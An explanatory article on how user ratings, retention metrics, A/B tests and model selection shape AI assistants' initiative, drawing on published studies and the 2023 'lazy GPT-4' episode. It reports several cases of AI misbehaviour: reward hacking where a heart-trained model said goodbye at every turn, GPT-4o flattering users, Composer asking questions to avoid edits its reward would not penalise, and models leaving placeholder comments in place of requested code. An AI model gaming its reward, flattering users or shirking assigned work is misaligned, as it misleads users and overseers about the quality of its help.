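# How user feedback, engagement metrics and A/B tests affect the initiative of AI assistants

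## What do companies measure, and how can it change an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, and coding tools such as Cursor, run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer requests and, increasingly, to carry them out. Companies revise these assistants many times a year and base many of the revisions on how people react to the current version. They record ratings, complaints, return visits, and which pieces of finished work users keep or undo. A user signal is any record of a user's reaction that a company can count. These signals can change an assistant's initiative, meaning how much it does without being told to.

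Suppose a user uploads a workbook and writes "my spreadsheet totals are wrong". One assistant says the formula in column F probably leaves out the last rows and explains how to extend it. Another asks whether the totals should include refunds, because the right formula depends on the answer. A third corrects the formula, checks the new total and hands back the file. A fourth does all that and also deletes two rows that looked like duplicates, renames a sheet and changes the date format.

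These responses don't line up on one scale from timid to bold. Initiative covers several behaviours:

- finishing work instead of advising on it, as when the assistant corrects the formula itself;
- acting unasked, as with the deleted rows;
- guessing instead of asking a clarifying question, which is a question by which the assistant finds out what the user wants before it answers or acts;
- continuing alone, which shows only on longer jobs: faced with twelve broken sheets, an assistant can work through them all or stop at each with a permission prompt, a request that the user approve the next action.

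An assistant can be high on one of these and low on another. It might ask about the refunds, then repair every total and touch nothing else. A new version might finish more work and also ask more questions, so the claim that assistants are "becoming more autonomous" can be right about one behaviour and wrong about another in the same release. User feedback can also differ by behaviour, since the same person may be delighted with the corrected total and furious about the missing rows.

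### What a company can count

A thumbs rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives to one response. It records the user's opinion at the moment of reading, and few users give one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a related signal, the heart-shaped "love" reaction in Meta AI, and found hearts on only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often marked a friendly goodbye. Such data probably includes few spreadsheet repairs. A user may also give a thumbs-up to a spreadsheet total well before noticing that two rows are missing. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how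 people's interactions with the assistant change over time.

In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two responses to the same request and picks one. Having one person compare both removes a good deal of noise, but the user still chooses before seeing the consequences. The choice also gives the company no information about anything the two responses have in common. If both guess that refunds belong in the total, the company can't learn from the user's pick that asking would have been better.

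Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day or a week. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on social chatbots, defines it as the fraction of users who return a given number of days after joining. Returning takes time, so it is harder to dismiss as politeness than a thumbs-up. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure on roughly these grounds to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, saying that people return because ChatGPT is useful to them. That will often be true, but retention doesn't measure why people return. A user who comes back because their spreadsheet totals broke again overnight counts as retained, while one whose workbook now works may have no reason to return.

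Companies also measure how much people use a product, but what these measures mean depends heavily on what the product is for. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) used mean conversation length as a proxy for engagement on Chai, a platform for social chatbots. In tests on randomised groups of 10,000 new users, discarding low-scoring replies lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. A longer conversation is plausibly what the user of a chat companion wants, but when someone needs help with a broken spreadsheet, it may mean that the assistant's first attempts failed.

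Ratings and retention agreed loosely in Han and colleagues' data. When the share of a user's first-day responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Han and colleagues controlled for some first-day habits, such as the number of prompts, but the result is still a correlation, and people who already like a product are likely both to rate it well and to return.

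Follow-up messages carry more detail than any button. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, point out an error, supply the correction or ask for something that was missing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found that more than half contained feedback. Praise was rare, and some of it was misplaced, because users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Feedback is also hard to detect at scale. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model prompted to find feedback in the study, caught 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Users who give up and close the window leave no message to classify.

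Finally, a company can use task-success telemetry, which consists of automatic records from which it infers whether a task succeeded. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor tracks whether the edits of its coding model, Composer, persist in the user's project. This shows what people do with the output and needs no effort from them. But an edit may persist only because nobody read it, and a good one may disappear because the project changed. The measure also misses advice and questions, which produce no edit to keep or revert, and this can reduce an assistant's initiative. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward did not penalise code that it had not written.

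### Reward signals and A/B tests

Reinforcement learning is the training method that lets a count of reactions change a model directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it works. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores each of its responses, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, usually combines several factors, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each affects how the model changes.

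Users can't rate every response during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what users would have done. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. If such a model scored the four spreadsheet responses and put the finished repair above the advice, training would make finished repairs more likely. Because language models generalise, the assistant may also become more likely to rewrite a letter or cancel a meeting where it used to suggest wording or list options, even if no developer set doing the job itself as a goal.

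A reward model can also pick up on the wrong feature. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When they trained Meta's model with a heavy weight on predicted hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn. This is reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" The drop shows that a reward for friendliness can change how often an assistant asks the user anything, although these are not clarifying questions.

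An A/B test, by contrast, compares versions of a product without changing the model. The company randomly assigns users to the versions and compares the average results of each group, called an arm. Random assignment spreads enthusiasts and sceptics evenly across the arms, apart from chance variation, so any difference in averages larger than chance would produce comes from the difference between versions. Han and colleagues ran a test with three arms, one for each weight on predicted hearts. The moderate weight raised the rate of actual hearts by 9.7% over the baseline, and the heavy weight by 28%.

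For the social chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, typically gave each arm 10% of the traffic and compared results over a week. They reported lift, the relative difference between the averages:

lift = 100 × (average in test arm ÷ average in control arm − 1)

If 40.0% of users return in the control arm and 40.4% in the test arm, the lift is 1%.

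Comparing two versions of an assistant measures the combined effect of all the changes between them. One of Meta's releases let AI characters generate a picture without being asked whenever the model judged that it would enrich the conversation, a fairly clear case of initiative. The release raised the breadth of engagement, roughly how regularly people used the characters, by 2.1% over the previous version. Nie and colleagues call the unrequested pictures the main driver, but the release included other improvements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 2.1% came from the pictures.

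### Training, selection and design

User signals can reach an assistant's behaviour by three routes, which I will keep apart by name: training, selection and design.

In training, the signal becomes part of the reward. Cursor does this with edits that users keep and other user responses, and Jackson and colleagues say that the company can ship a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Other developers trust the signals less. Nie and colleagues tried five and kept two, whether the user continues within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up. They used these only to pick examples for the model to imitate. Their main reward came from the judgements of trained annotators, and they describe the use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of dissatisfied follow-ups helped on short test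 questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

In selection, the company finishes several candidate versions and then releases the one that users respond to best. It doesn't use those responses to train any of the candidates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose an update of its GPT-4o model this way in April 2025, from a handful of finalists, and that the winner's users were more likely to come back daily. The practice is also common among social chatbots. Chai AI says in its press release *Post Training to Achieve SOTA MoE* (2026) that it tested its own variants of four models against engagement and retention, and it claims a 4% gain in retention at day 30 for its latest model. A company can use the same signal for both training and selection. Han and colleagues used predicted hearts as a reward in training, and they also recommend using them to decide whether to release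 a version, because the predictions had closely tracked the live heart rate across ten earlier model versions (a correlation of 0.95).

A company can change an assistant's behavior through design, without changing the model itself. A product team that reads many complaints about permission prompts might add an "approve all" button. Or it might edit the system prompt, the instructions the developer places before every conversation, to tell the assistant to make a correction instead of describing it. Such edits take effect quickly. When the April 2025 update went wrong, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, then started restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

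To explain why a new version behaves differently, a researcher who can run the model without its system prompt can check whether the new behaviour disappears, which would point to design. Training and selection are much harder to tell apart from outside, since both leave the behaviour in the model itself. Only the company's records of its rewards and release decisions would show which was responsible.

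### How selection can move a behaviour that nobody chose

Selection is the least obvious of these mechanisms, and an invented example makes it easier to follow. A company has an assistant that takes some unrequested action in 10% of its responses. Its engineers build five new candidates to improve accuracy and speed. Small differences in the training data happen to leave the candidates with slightly different habits, and an A/B test with one arm for each gives these results:

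| Candidate | Responses with an unrequested action | Users who return the next day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 39.7% |
| B | 9% | 40.1% |
| C | 10% | 40.0% |
| D | 11% | 40.2% |
| E | 12% | 40.4% |

The company releases E because it has the best return rate. Nobody looks at the rates in the middle column, and perhaps nobody has measured them. The next five candidates start from E, so their rates vary around 12%. If the most active candidate wins every time, the rate reaches 20% after five releases without anyone having discussed the increase.

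Real candidates also differ in tone, speed and accuracy, so the most active one will often lose. What counts is how strongly the habit and the return rate go together across candidates. If both vary in the familiar bell-shaped way, the average change in the habit per release is

1.16 × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the habit among the candidates, ρ is its correlation with the return rate, and 1.16 is how many standard deviations the best of five random draws lies above the mean on average. With a spread of 1.5 percentage points and a modest correlation of 0.3, the habit grows by about half a point per release. Twenty releases would take it from 10% to roughly 20%.

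If ρ is zero, the procedure no longer pushes the habit upward. The habit can still change, because the company picks each release more or less at random from five slightly different candidates. After twenty releases, the habit could easily be six or seven points from where it began, but it is as likely to have fallen as risen. A rise over one product's history is therefore weak evidence that users rewarded the behaviour. If unrequested changes annoy people enough to keep them away, ρ is negative and the same procedure produces a more restrained assistant.

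The habit itself need not cause the correlation. Suppose the training data that makes a candidate model quicker to act also makes it more accurate, and users return for the accuracy. Unrequested actions will then become more common with each release, even if users mildly dislike them. So selection pushes a behaviour in a steady direction only if the behaviour affects the metric or is correlated with something else that does.

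## Do users prefer finished work to advice?

OpenAI's data on ChatGPT suggest, if anything, that advice does better on these signals than finished work, though the evidence is weaker than it first seems. The opposite is easy to assume, because someone whose spreadsheet totals are wrong wants correct totals, and an explanation of the formula in column F still leaves them to fix it. If users generally prefer finished work, training and selection will both push assistants towards doing the job themselves.

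### What people ask ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. The sample covers the free and paid consumer plans from May 2024 to June 2025, and excludes business accounts and anyone who had opted out of model training. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the messages by what the user wanted, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read any of the messages.

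Asking means seeking information or advice to know more or decide better, such as how to create a quarterly budget. Doing means requesting something that the model will mostly produce, such as a more formal version of an email. Expressing covers messages that do neither. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing.

In July 2024, Asking and Doing each made up about 46% of ChatGPT messages. By late June 2025, Asking had risen to 51.6% and Doing had fallen to 34.6%. But daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion over roughly the same year, so people were sending about four times as many Doing requests as before. Users also seem to have taken some work elsewhere. Technical Help, the topic that includes programming, fell from 12% of messages to around 5%, possibly because programmers had moved to dedicated coding tools.

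Outside researchers can't rerun this analysis, because OpenAI doesn't release the conversations. In a separate paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the three categories to the complete chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. Over that time, the share that delegated a task did not grow, even though models became far better at finishing work. The share that sought information fell only modestly, while expressing grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. The volunteers came from a platform for online gig work and two-thirds were men, so other populations may differ.

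### Were people happier with advice?

Chatterji and colleagues estimated satisfaction by having GPT-5 read the user's next message and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. Asking messages were substantially more likely than Doing messages to be labeled good. They also report that direct user feedback showed the same pattern, but give no figures. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the premise that users reward finished work more than advice.

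The satisfaction label is not very reliable, however. On 149 test messages, its agreement with the most common human label had a kappa of only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human annotators also agreed little with each other (0.20). The sorting into Asking, Doing and Expressing did much better, at 0.74, and its errors leaned towards Doing. So Asking probably does lead in number of messages, but its lead in satisfaction is less certain.

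As a second check, the team compared the labels with thumbs ratings on roughly 60,000 responses that the user had followed with another message. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labeled good as bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely. The labels therefore identify satisfied users fairly well but miss many dissatisfied ones.

Those misses may not fall evenly on requests for finished work and requests for advice. A user who wanted a friendly email and got a stiff one will probably object in the next message, but a user who got a wrong answer about a drug interaction may well say thank you, because they can't tell it's wrong. And a user who gets the email they wanted may paste it and leave without sending another message for the classifier to label. These differences would make advice look better than it is.

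A bigger difficulty is that Asking and Doing describe the user's message, whereas the premise concerns the assistant's reply. People who asked for advice seemed happier with what they got than people who asked for work, but the data don't show whether someone who writes "my spreadsheet totals are wrong" would rather have the explanation or the repaired file. Testing that would take an experiment in which some users get advice and others get finished work for the same kind of request.

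The mix of tasks also complicates the comparison, because part of Doing's lower score may reflect how often ChatGPT got images and code wrong. Doing includes many requests for images, which fall under Multimedia, the topic with the lowest ratio of good to bad labels, at 1.7. Technical Help had the second lowest, at 2.7.

Training depends on which of several responses to the same prompt scores higher, so it isn't directly affected by the fact that people with questions are happier on the whole than people who want drafts. But a reward model built from ratings of single responses is more easily skewed by that difference. If most of the praised responses in its data happen to be advice, it may score advice higher even when the user asked for a finished letter.

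### Delegation in the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic tracks something similar for its assistant, Claude, in its Anthropic Economic Index reports. An automated classifier sorts conversations into five patterns, which the reports combine into two groups. "Automation" covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual one. "Augmentation" covers task iteration, in which the user and Claude work on something together; learning, in which the user wants an explanation; and validation, in which the user wants their own work checked.

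On the Index's web page, Anthropic describes the split as showing whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". That is different from a split between advice and finished work. For example, a user who goes through six drafts of a cover letter with Claude ends up with a finished letter, but the conversation may still count as augmentation. OpenAI's scheme would classify the same requests as Doing. Of Anthropic's five patterns, only learning and validation look much like advice.

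The shares on Claude.ai, the consumer product, have both risen and fallen. The figures up to November 2025 come from the January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026). The figure for February 2026 comes from PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the March edition.

| Month of the data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
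| August 2025 | about 47% | about 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | – |

Directive conversations, in which users hand Claude a whole task, had become more common by August 2025, but more than half of that rise had gone three months later. Anthropic still reads the longer trend as one towards automation, and suggests that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude step by step. The return to augmentation came mainly from task iteration rather than learning, so users still wanted finished work but were taking more part in producing it.

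Consumer chat data also excludes much of the heaviest delegation. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business use through its API, which lets other software call Claude directly, against about 50% on Claude.ai. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that coding tasks have continued to move from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accounts for a large share of the traffic. Delegation could therefore be growing elsewhere even if its share on Claude.ai is stable.

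### Why delegating more is not the same as rating it higher

Handing over a task shows that a user wants the result and trusts the assistant enough to try delegating, but not that the user liked the result or would have liked advice less. People delegate because they are short of time, can't do the job themselves, or are using a product that makes delegating the easiest option.

How much users delegate depends a good deal on the product. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how far users left decisions to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, another of the company's products. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same tasks, and the rest because they produced different things. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and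 Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A rating gap of 0.26 points remained when both sides used Sonnet-class models. Different people may choose the two products, but the same writer could also send one prompt in Claude Code and thirteen in chat without wanting a different amount of help.

ChatGPT users asked for more images even though they were comparatively unhappy with them. Chatterji and colleagues found that Multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7% of messages in a year, despite having the worst ratio of good to bad labels. The growth is therefore not a sign of approval.

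Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions, and found that those who delegated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and prospects. This looks closer to evidence of approval, but the survey asked about their working lives, not about the work Claude had delivered. People who were already enthusiastic about AI may also delegate more. Controlling for how long people had used Claude hardly changed the result, but length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm.

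Experienced users, though, seem to delegate less. In the March data, users who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer directive instructions than newer ones. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, or 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. This goes against the company's earlier guess that sophisticated users would automate more. However, Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and the data left out people who had stopped using the product. The finding is suggestive evidence that experienced users want a say in the work, but it doesn't show that they want advice instead.

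### Who rates, and what a rating rewards

Ratings are limited evidence of what users prefer, because very few people give them and those who do don't resemble everyone else. Chatterji and colleagues found 60,000 rated responses in a sample of one ChatGPT conversation in 10,000. Published volumes imply about 500 billion ChatGPT messages over the year, so the sample should contain about 50 million, of which roughly one in a thousand was a rated response. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores the users OpenAI excluded and the ratings that weren't followed by another message. The rate is close to that of heart reactions in Meta AI.

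With so few raters, small differences in who leaves a rating can outweigh real differences in satisfaction. Suppose 100,000 people get advice about their spreadsheet and another 100,000 get a repaired file, and 80% of each group are satisfied. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 2 times in 1,000. Satisfied users press thumbs-up once in 1,000 after advice but twice in 1,000 after a repair, out of relief. The company sees 80 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down for advice, an approval rate of 67%. For repairs it sees 160 and 40, or 80%. Finished work appears more popular by 13 points, although both groups are equally satisfied.

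Feedback depends on how users give it as well as on who they are. In OpenAI's sample, 86% of thumbs ratings were positive, but Liu and colleagues found very little praise in users' follow-up messages. The different users and dates may explain part of the contrast. Users who want something fixed also have a reason to type a follow-up, which may get it fixed, rather than press thumbs-down, which won't. A company that trains on thumbs ratings and one that trains on follow-ups could draw opposite conclusions about the same users. Two analyses of follow-up messages can also give different results. By July 2025, OpenAI's classifier was labeling more than four exchanges good for every one it labeled bad, but the company hasn't published the classifier's instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much silent acceptance it counted as good.

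Another source of error is what raters can see. A user can tell at a glance that an answer is long, well laid out and apparently complete. Checking whether it is right may take an hour. Length bias is a preference for the longer of two answers beyond anything the extra length adds in quality. A common way to model such choices is

log-odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = a × (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

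If b is zero, only quality affects the choice. If a is 1 for each point of quality and b is 0.5 for each extra hundred words, an answer that is one point worse but 300 words longer has log-odds of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and wins about 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will favour padding. To detect the bias, a researcher needs either an independent measure of quality, such as whether code runs, or pairs of answers that differ only in length.

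Length bias can favour advice over finished work, because advice can run to several paragraphs while a repaired spreadsheet may come with a one-word message. The related bias towards answers that look complete is more likely to favour finished work. A full set of corrected sheets looks better than one corrected sheet and a question about refunds, even if the assistant guessed wrongly about the refunds in every sheet. Users also sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer. Programmers who complain when an assistant leaves out half the code need the missing code, and a company that corrects too strongly for length could penalise completeness.

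### Where the premise holds

The case that users prefer finished output to advice is strongest for work-related messages. Among those sent to ChatGPT, 56% were Doing and 35% Asking, and Doing requests for writing alone made up nearly 35% of the total. About two-thirds of all writing requests, at work or not, asked ChatGPT to change text that the user had supplied. Advice alone would leave these users to make the changes themselves. They have said what they want and can compare the new version with the old one, so a higher rating for the finished edit would probably be informative.

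Even at work, how often people seek advice rather than finished work depends on their job. Chatterji and colleagues classed 47% of work messages from people in computer-related occupations as Asking, against 32% from people in non-professional ones. Work messages in the Technical Help category were split evenly between Asking and Doing. A programmer may want a bug explained because they will have to maintain the code.

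Outside work, people often come to an assistant for advice. In Anthropic's June data, explanations and recommendations were the main output of 47% of personal conversations in chat and Cowork, while documents were the main output of only 6%. At work, documents and reports were the most common main output, at 20%. Someone deciding whether to see a doctor about a knee has no task to delegate, and booking the appointment wouldn't help them decide. Use also varies between groups. Among survey respondents, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men after controlling for occupation, although women made up only 12% of the sample.

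Knowing that users want finished work also doesn't tell us how many decisions they want the assistant to make. Translation was among the outputs that left Claude the least to decide, while websites and games were among those that left it the most.

The evidence that users prefer finished work to advice seems strongest for businesses that run Claude inside their own software, where most use is automation and there may be nobody to read advice. Often there is also nobody to rate the response, so these are the customers whose ratings a company is least likely to have. For everyone else, whether they prefer finished work depends on what they asked for.

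## What did the "lazy GPT-4" complaints change?

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that it gave them instructions or fragments when they asked for finished work. Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked GPT-4 for a list of upcoming dates, and it first suggested that he try another tool. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it gave him a few examples to use as a template. Semafor reported both cases that November, along with similar complaints from other professionals. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, ran informal tests and thought the complaints might be true. According to CIO Dive, he found that the system could still do the tasks but prompted users to do them instead.

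The laziness users complained about concerns only one kind of initiative, finishing work instead of advising on it. Wensing had requested 50 lines of code and wanted all 50. He didn't want the assistant to act without being asked or to stop asking questions.

### OpenAI's replies

In December, OpenAI responded through the ChatGPT account on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that, in follow-up posts, OpenAI said only some prompts might have got worse, and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice. OpenAI added that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in writing style and in how often they refuse.

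The users' complaints could be accurate even though OpenAI hadn't updated the model since 11 November. Wensing complained after that date, so the November version may itself have left work unfinished. OpenAI's statement also covers only the model, not ChatGPT's system prompt. Semafor reported that two OpenAI employees had already blamed a known software bug for at least some of the cases.

OpenAI also said that it decides on releases by testing a new model offline and in online A/B tests, then judging from the results whether the model is better for real users. If the November version went through this process, the tests did not prevent the complaints. An average can easily hide this kind of problem. Suppose 5% of requests are for long pieces of code, and the share of users satisfied with the responses to those requests falls from 80% to 40%. Overall satisfaction drops by two points, which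 a gain of just over two points on all other requests would cancel.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, an updated preview of GPT-4 Turbo, then its newest model. The announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), describes the update as more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" in which the model doesn't complete a task. It doesn't explain what caused the problem or how OpenAI tried to fix it.

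The new version was at first a model for developers. TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* warned that people using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 might still notice problems. On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). He didn't say what had changed either, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* remarked that the method wasn't obvious.

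### Aider's test for unfinished code

Aider is a coding tool that sends a user's request to a language model and applies the model's edits to the user's files. Its developer already had a suite of 133 small Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo left code out on only two or three of them, the longest ones. The developer therefore built a test from longer files, which Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes.

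The test has 89 refactoring tasks from nine popular open-source projects. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. In each task, the model has to move a long function out of its class, make it a separate function with the same name, and update the places that call it. The developer chose functions that don't depend on the rest of the class, so the job is mostly cutting and pasting. It's also tedious, and a model can easily shorten it by writing a comment such as "…include original method body…" in place of the code.

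An automatic check then looks for four things:

- the edited file is valid Python;
- the new function exists outside the class;
- it contains about as many program elements, such as calls and assignments, as the original;
- the class is still there and has shrunk by about the same amount.

The third condition detects missing code. Python's parser ignores comments when it breaks a program into elements, so a function whose body is just a comment has far too few elements. The developer separately counted tasks in which the model had added a "lazy comment", typically one containing "…". The check shows that the model moved roughly all of the code, but not that the new code works.

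In Aider's existing edit format, SEARCH/REPLACE, the model writes out a passage of existing code and then its replacement. Using this format, the November model, gpt-4-1106-preview, passed 20% of the tasks and left lazy comments in 12 of them. The developer then had the same model write its edits as unified diffs, a standard format that marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. It passed 61% of the tasks and left lazy comments in four.

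| Model | SEARCH/REPLACE | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | better than November | worse than November |

Fewer lazy comments probably don't explain most of the gain from 20% to 61%. About 36 more tasks passed, and at most 12 of those could have had a lazy comment before. The other failures could include code that the model dropped without a comment, but also edits that Aider couldn't apply. Failed edits were common, and on the older exercises they became nine times as frequent when the developer switched off the software that repairs slightly malformed diffs. The score therefore measures how well a model works with an edit format, which depends only partly on laziness.

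Even so, the number of lazy comments fell by two-thirds with no change to the model. The developer attributes this to the fact that diffs usually go to a program, so the model is less likely to leave informal notes for a human reader. That is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate this cause. Popular tricks such as telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000 lowered the scores in both formats.

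The June and November models scored similarly, even though 28% of the files were too large for the June model to read. Of the files it could read, the June model passed about 36% with the old format and 82% with diffs. The November model may therefore have been worse than its predecessor at finishing this kind of work, as users claimed. Confirming this would require the November model's results on the same smaller files, since the large ones are probably harder.

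Aider's developer reran the test when the January model came out. *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model scored worse than the November model with diffs but better with SEARCH/REPLACE. The developer concluded that the new model seemed lazier overall, because even its improved SEARCH/REPLACE score was lower than either model's score with diffs. That conclusion makes sense for someone choosing the best combination of model and format for a coding tool, but a developer whose product used something like the older SEARCH/REPLACE format might have found that OpenAI's fix worked.

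In April 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which scored 34%. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin". Comparing its score with scores from another edit format means little, because the November model scored 20% with one format and 61% with another. On the 133 older exercises, the April model scored 62% and other GPT-4 models scored 63–66%, a gap the developer thought was probably due to chance. Aider kept the November model, which users had complained about, as its default.

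### How a change in format can look like a loss of ability

Aider's scores rose when only the format of the edits changed. An earlier paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, when many users already believed the model was declining. A change in format made the June version look much worse even though its code had improved.

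One of their tests used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs and checks the answers. The prompt asked for code only. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's unedited answers in March and 10% in June. But the June version had wrapped its code in the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code, which stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed all text that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems, while the March version stayed at 52%.

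GPT-4 had therefore become better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Automatic records of whether the generated programs ran would have shown a sharp decline, but someone reading the answers in a chat window would have seen tidier code that was more often right.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the paper for lacking the test with the extra text removed. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. They also objected that the paper's mathematics test used only prime numbers. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, so it failed almost the whole test, but it would have passed nearly all of a test made up of composite numbers.

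Chen and colleagues responded with a revised test of half primes and half composites. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, roughly what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June version typically replied with just "No", and the average response shrank from 638 characters to four. This resembles the later complaints more closely than the formatting problem does, because the model had stopped doing part of the work the user asked for.

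New versions are also hard to judge because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. On a survey of opinions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so most of the change was not due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that this study and several later ones don't state the smallest change they could have detected. Users who compare today's answer with one they remember from October have even weaker evidence of a change.

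### The winter break hypothesis

If OpenAI hadn't updated the model since 11 November, something else might have changed, and some users suggested it was the date. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the current date, and people write less at work in December, so a model trained on human text might have learned to do the same. On this theory, an assistant could start doing less without any new training, release decision or product change.

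Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the idea by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task many times, with a date in either May or December in the system prompt. He collected 477 responses for each month and found an average length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test estimated the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large at less than one in four million.

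Attempts to reproduce the result had mixed success. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that response lengths don't follow the bell-shaped distribution that the t-test assumes. Van der Watt (2023) reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. But TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that others had independently reproduced Lynch's finding.

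Arawjo's objection to the t-test is not very strong by itself, since the test usually copes well with uneven data when each group has 477 responses. His failure to find a difference matters more, but how much depends on how many responses he used. Lynch's figures imply that individual responses varied by roughly 630 around their average. With that much variation, a repeat would need about 140 responses for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size Lynch found. A smaller sample could easily miss it.

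A bigger weakness is that Lynch compared only two system prompts, one dated May and one dated December. Later research shows that almost any change of date can alter a model's output. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six smaller, openly available models identical questions under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Between any two dates, the length of an individual answer changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Some answers got longer and others got shorter, so these changes don't mean that one date produced longer answers overall. But they show that a difference between Lynch's two prompts may have nothing to do with winter.

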